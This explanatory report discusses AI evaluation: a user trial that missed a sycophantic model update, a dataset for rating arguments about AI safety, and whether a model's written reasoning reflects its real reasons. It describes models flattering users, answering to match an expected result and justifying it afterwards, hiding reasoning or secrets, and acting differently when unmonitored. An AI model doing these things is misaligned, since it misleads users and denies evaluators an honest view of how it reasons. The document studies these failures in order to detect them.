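The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results correctly showed that people liked the new model. But people may like a model because it agrees with them, so the trial couldn't distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

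OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which it believes helped make the model more sycophantic. The trial then used the same kind of ratings to judge the model, so sycophancy that raised those ratings was unlikely to show up as a fault.

The expert testers came closer to finding the fault, but they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against the positive results from users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

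The case doesn't show that expert side-by-side evaluation would have worked, because ordinary users made the comparisons and the experts tested the model informally. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. But highlights and tags could have made the testers' concern easier to act on, since ten highlighted passages in which the model endorsed a bad decision would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off.

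### Rating arguments about AI safety

Some questions about AI safety have no answer key and no experiment that can settle them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, a dataset for testing how well models judge arguments on such questions. It has 560 short texts that each take a position on a topic in AI risk, philosophy, decision theory or another field. Experts gave 2,140 ratings to 1,461 arguments against those positions.

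The researchers rate arguments because experts can often agree on whether an objection is good without agreeing on who is right. An earlier paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), explains the scoring. Raters give each argument seven scores from 0 to 1. The two most important are centrality, which is how much the position depends on the claim under attack, and strength, which is how well the argument refutes that claim.

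Suppose someone argues that perfect memory makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous. A critic replies that memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. The reply has high strength because the example refutes the claim that memory necessarily makes an agent dangerous. Its centrality is very low because the first person never made that claim. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, so the reply would score poorly.

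LMCA rates arguments one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. Cooper and colleagues don't test the two formats on human raters, but they explain why absolute scores are useful for evaluating models. Developers who want a model to produce a strong objection to a safety plan need to know whether the objection is strong, and a comparison with a weak one wouldn't show that. Single ratings also work when a position has only one argument against it, as 163 of the 442 positions did in the earlier version. When a position has several, researchers can still use the scores to rank them.

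Raters usually saw arguments against the same position one after another, so the ratings involve some comparison. Raters couldn't see the source of each argument, but the researchers say AI writing was often easy to recognize.

To test agreement, four to six people rated about 50 arguments independently and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The discussion narrowed most large disagreements to within 0.3 points. In one case, raters largely agreed on an argument's strength even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, over how to read a text, how convincing an example was, and whether a position already accounted for the objection.

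Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments in the full dataset, and fewer than half could have had a second rater. A model's score on LMCA therefore largely measures how closely its ratings match Cooper's. Epoch AI, which also reports the results, describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because expert ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 0.85.

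A strong objection shows a weakness in an argument that a system is safe, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. Weak objections don't prove that the system is safe either, because the best objection may be one that nobody has thought of.

### Written reasoning and the model's actual reasons

Annotators can judge only the reasoning a model writes down. The model may have reached its answer another way and written the explanation afterward, or it may have left out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

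Suppose someone asks the filter question and adds that their manager expects the answer to be 1%. The model answers 1% and gives a calculation that assumes the filters are independent. An annotator can correctly highlight that assumption, but the model may have chosen 1% to match the manager's expectation and added the calculation to support it. If so, teaching the model about independence won't fix the problem, and the model may justify the expected answer another way.

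A side-by-side evaluation could help test for this. Because a model's answers can vary by chance, organizers could run the same question many times with and without the manager's comment, then show annotators the results in pairs. If the comment makes the model answer 1% much more often, but its reasoning rarely mentions the manager, the written reasoning leaves out an important influence.

The studies of inserted claims and false physics steps described earlier show that some written steps have little to do with the answer, but not how often a model hides or omits its real reasons.

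Developers treat hidden reasoning as a risk in its own right. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the abilities relevant to whether the model could cause harm. A model that can work through a difficult plan without writing it down could produce a harmless-looking trace in which an expert checking every sentence would find nothing wrong.

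How much this matters depends on what the evaluation is for. If a company wants to know whether the filters will miss 1% of harmful messages, it needs a sound argument, no matter how the model came up with it. A mathematical proof is just as valid if the model guessed the result first. But to predict how the model will behave in a new situation, a sound argument isn't enough, because the model may not be following it.

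A trace that isn't fully faithful can still reveal harmful details, as in *TRACE*, or overridden refusals, as in *HarmThoughts*. Such a passage is a real problem if anyone can read the trace. Finding no such passages is much weaker evidence of safety, especially if training has rewarded the model for persuading its evaluators.

To find out whether a model is safe, organizers need to test what it does as well as what it writes. They can change the situation and see whether its behavior changes, or give it a chance to break a rule when nothing obvious suggests it is being monitored. Experts can then compare the model's written reasoning with its behavior and mark any action that the reasoning doesn't explain.
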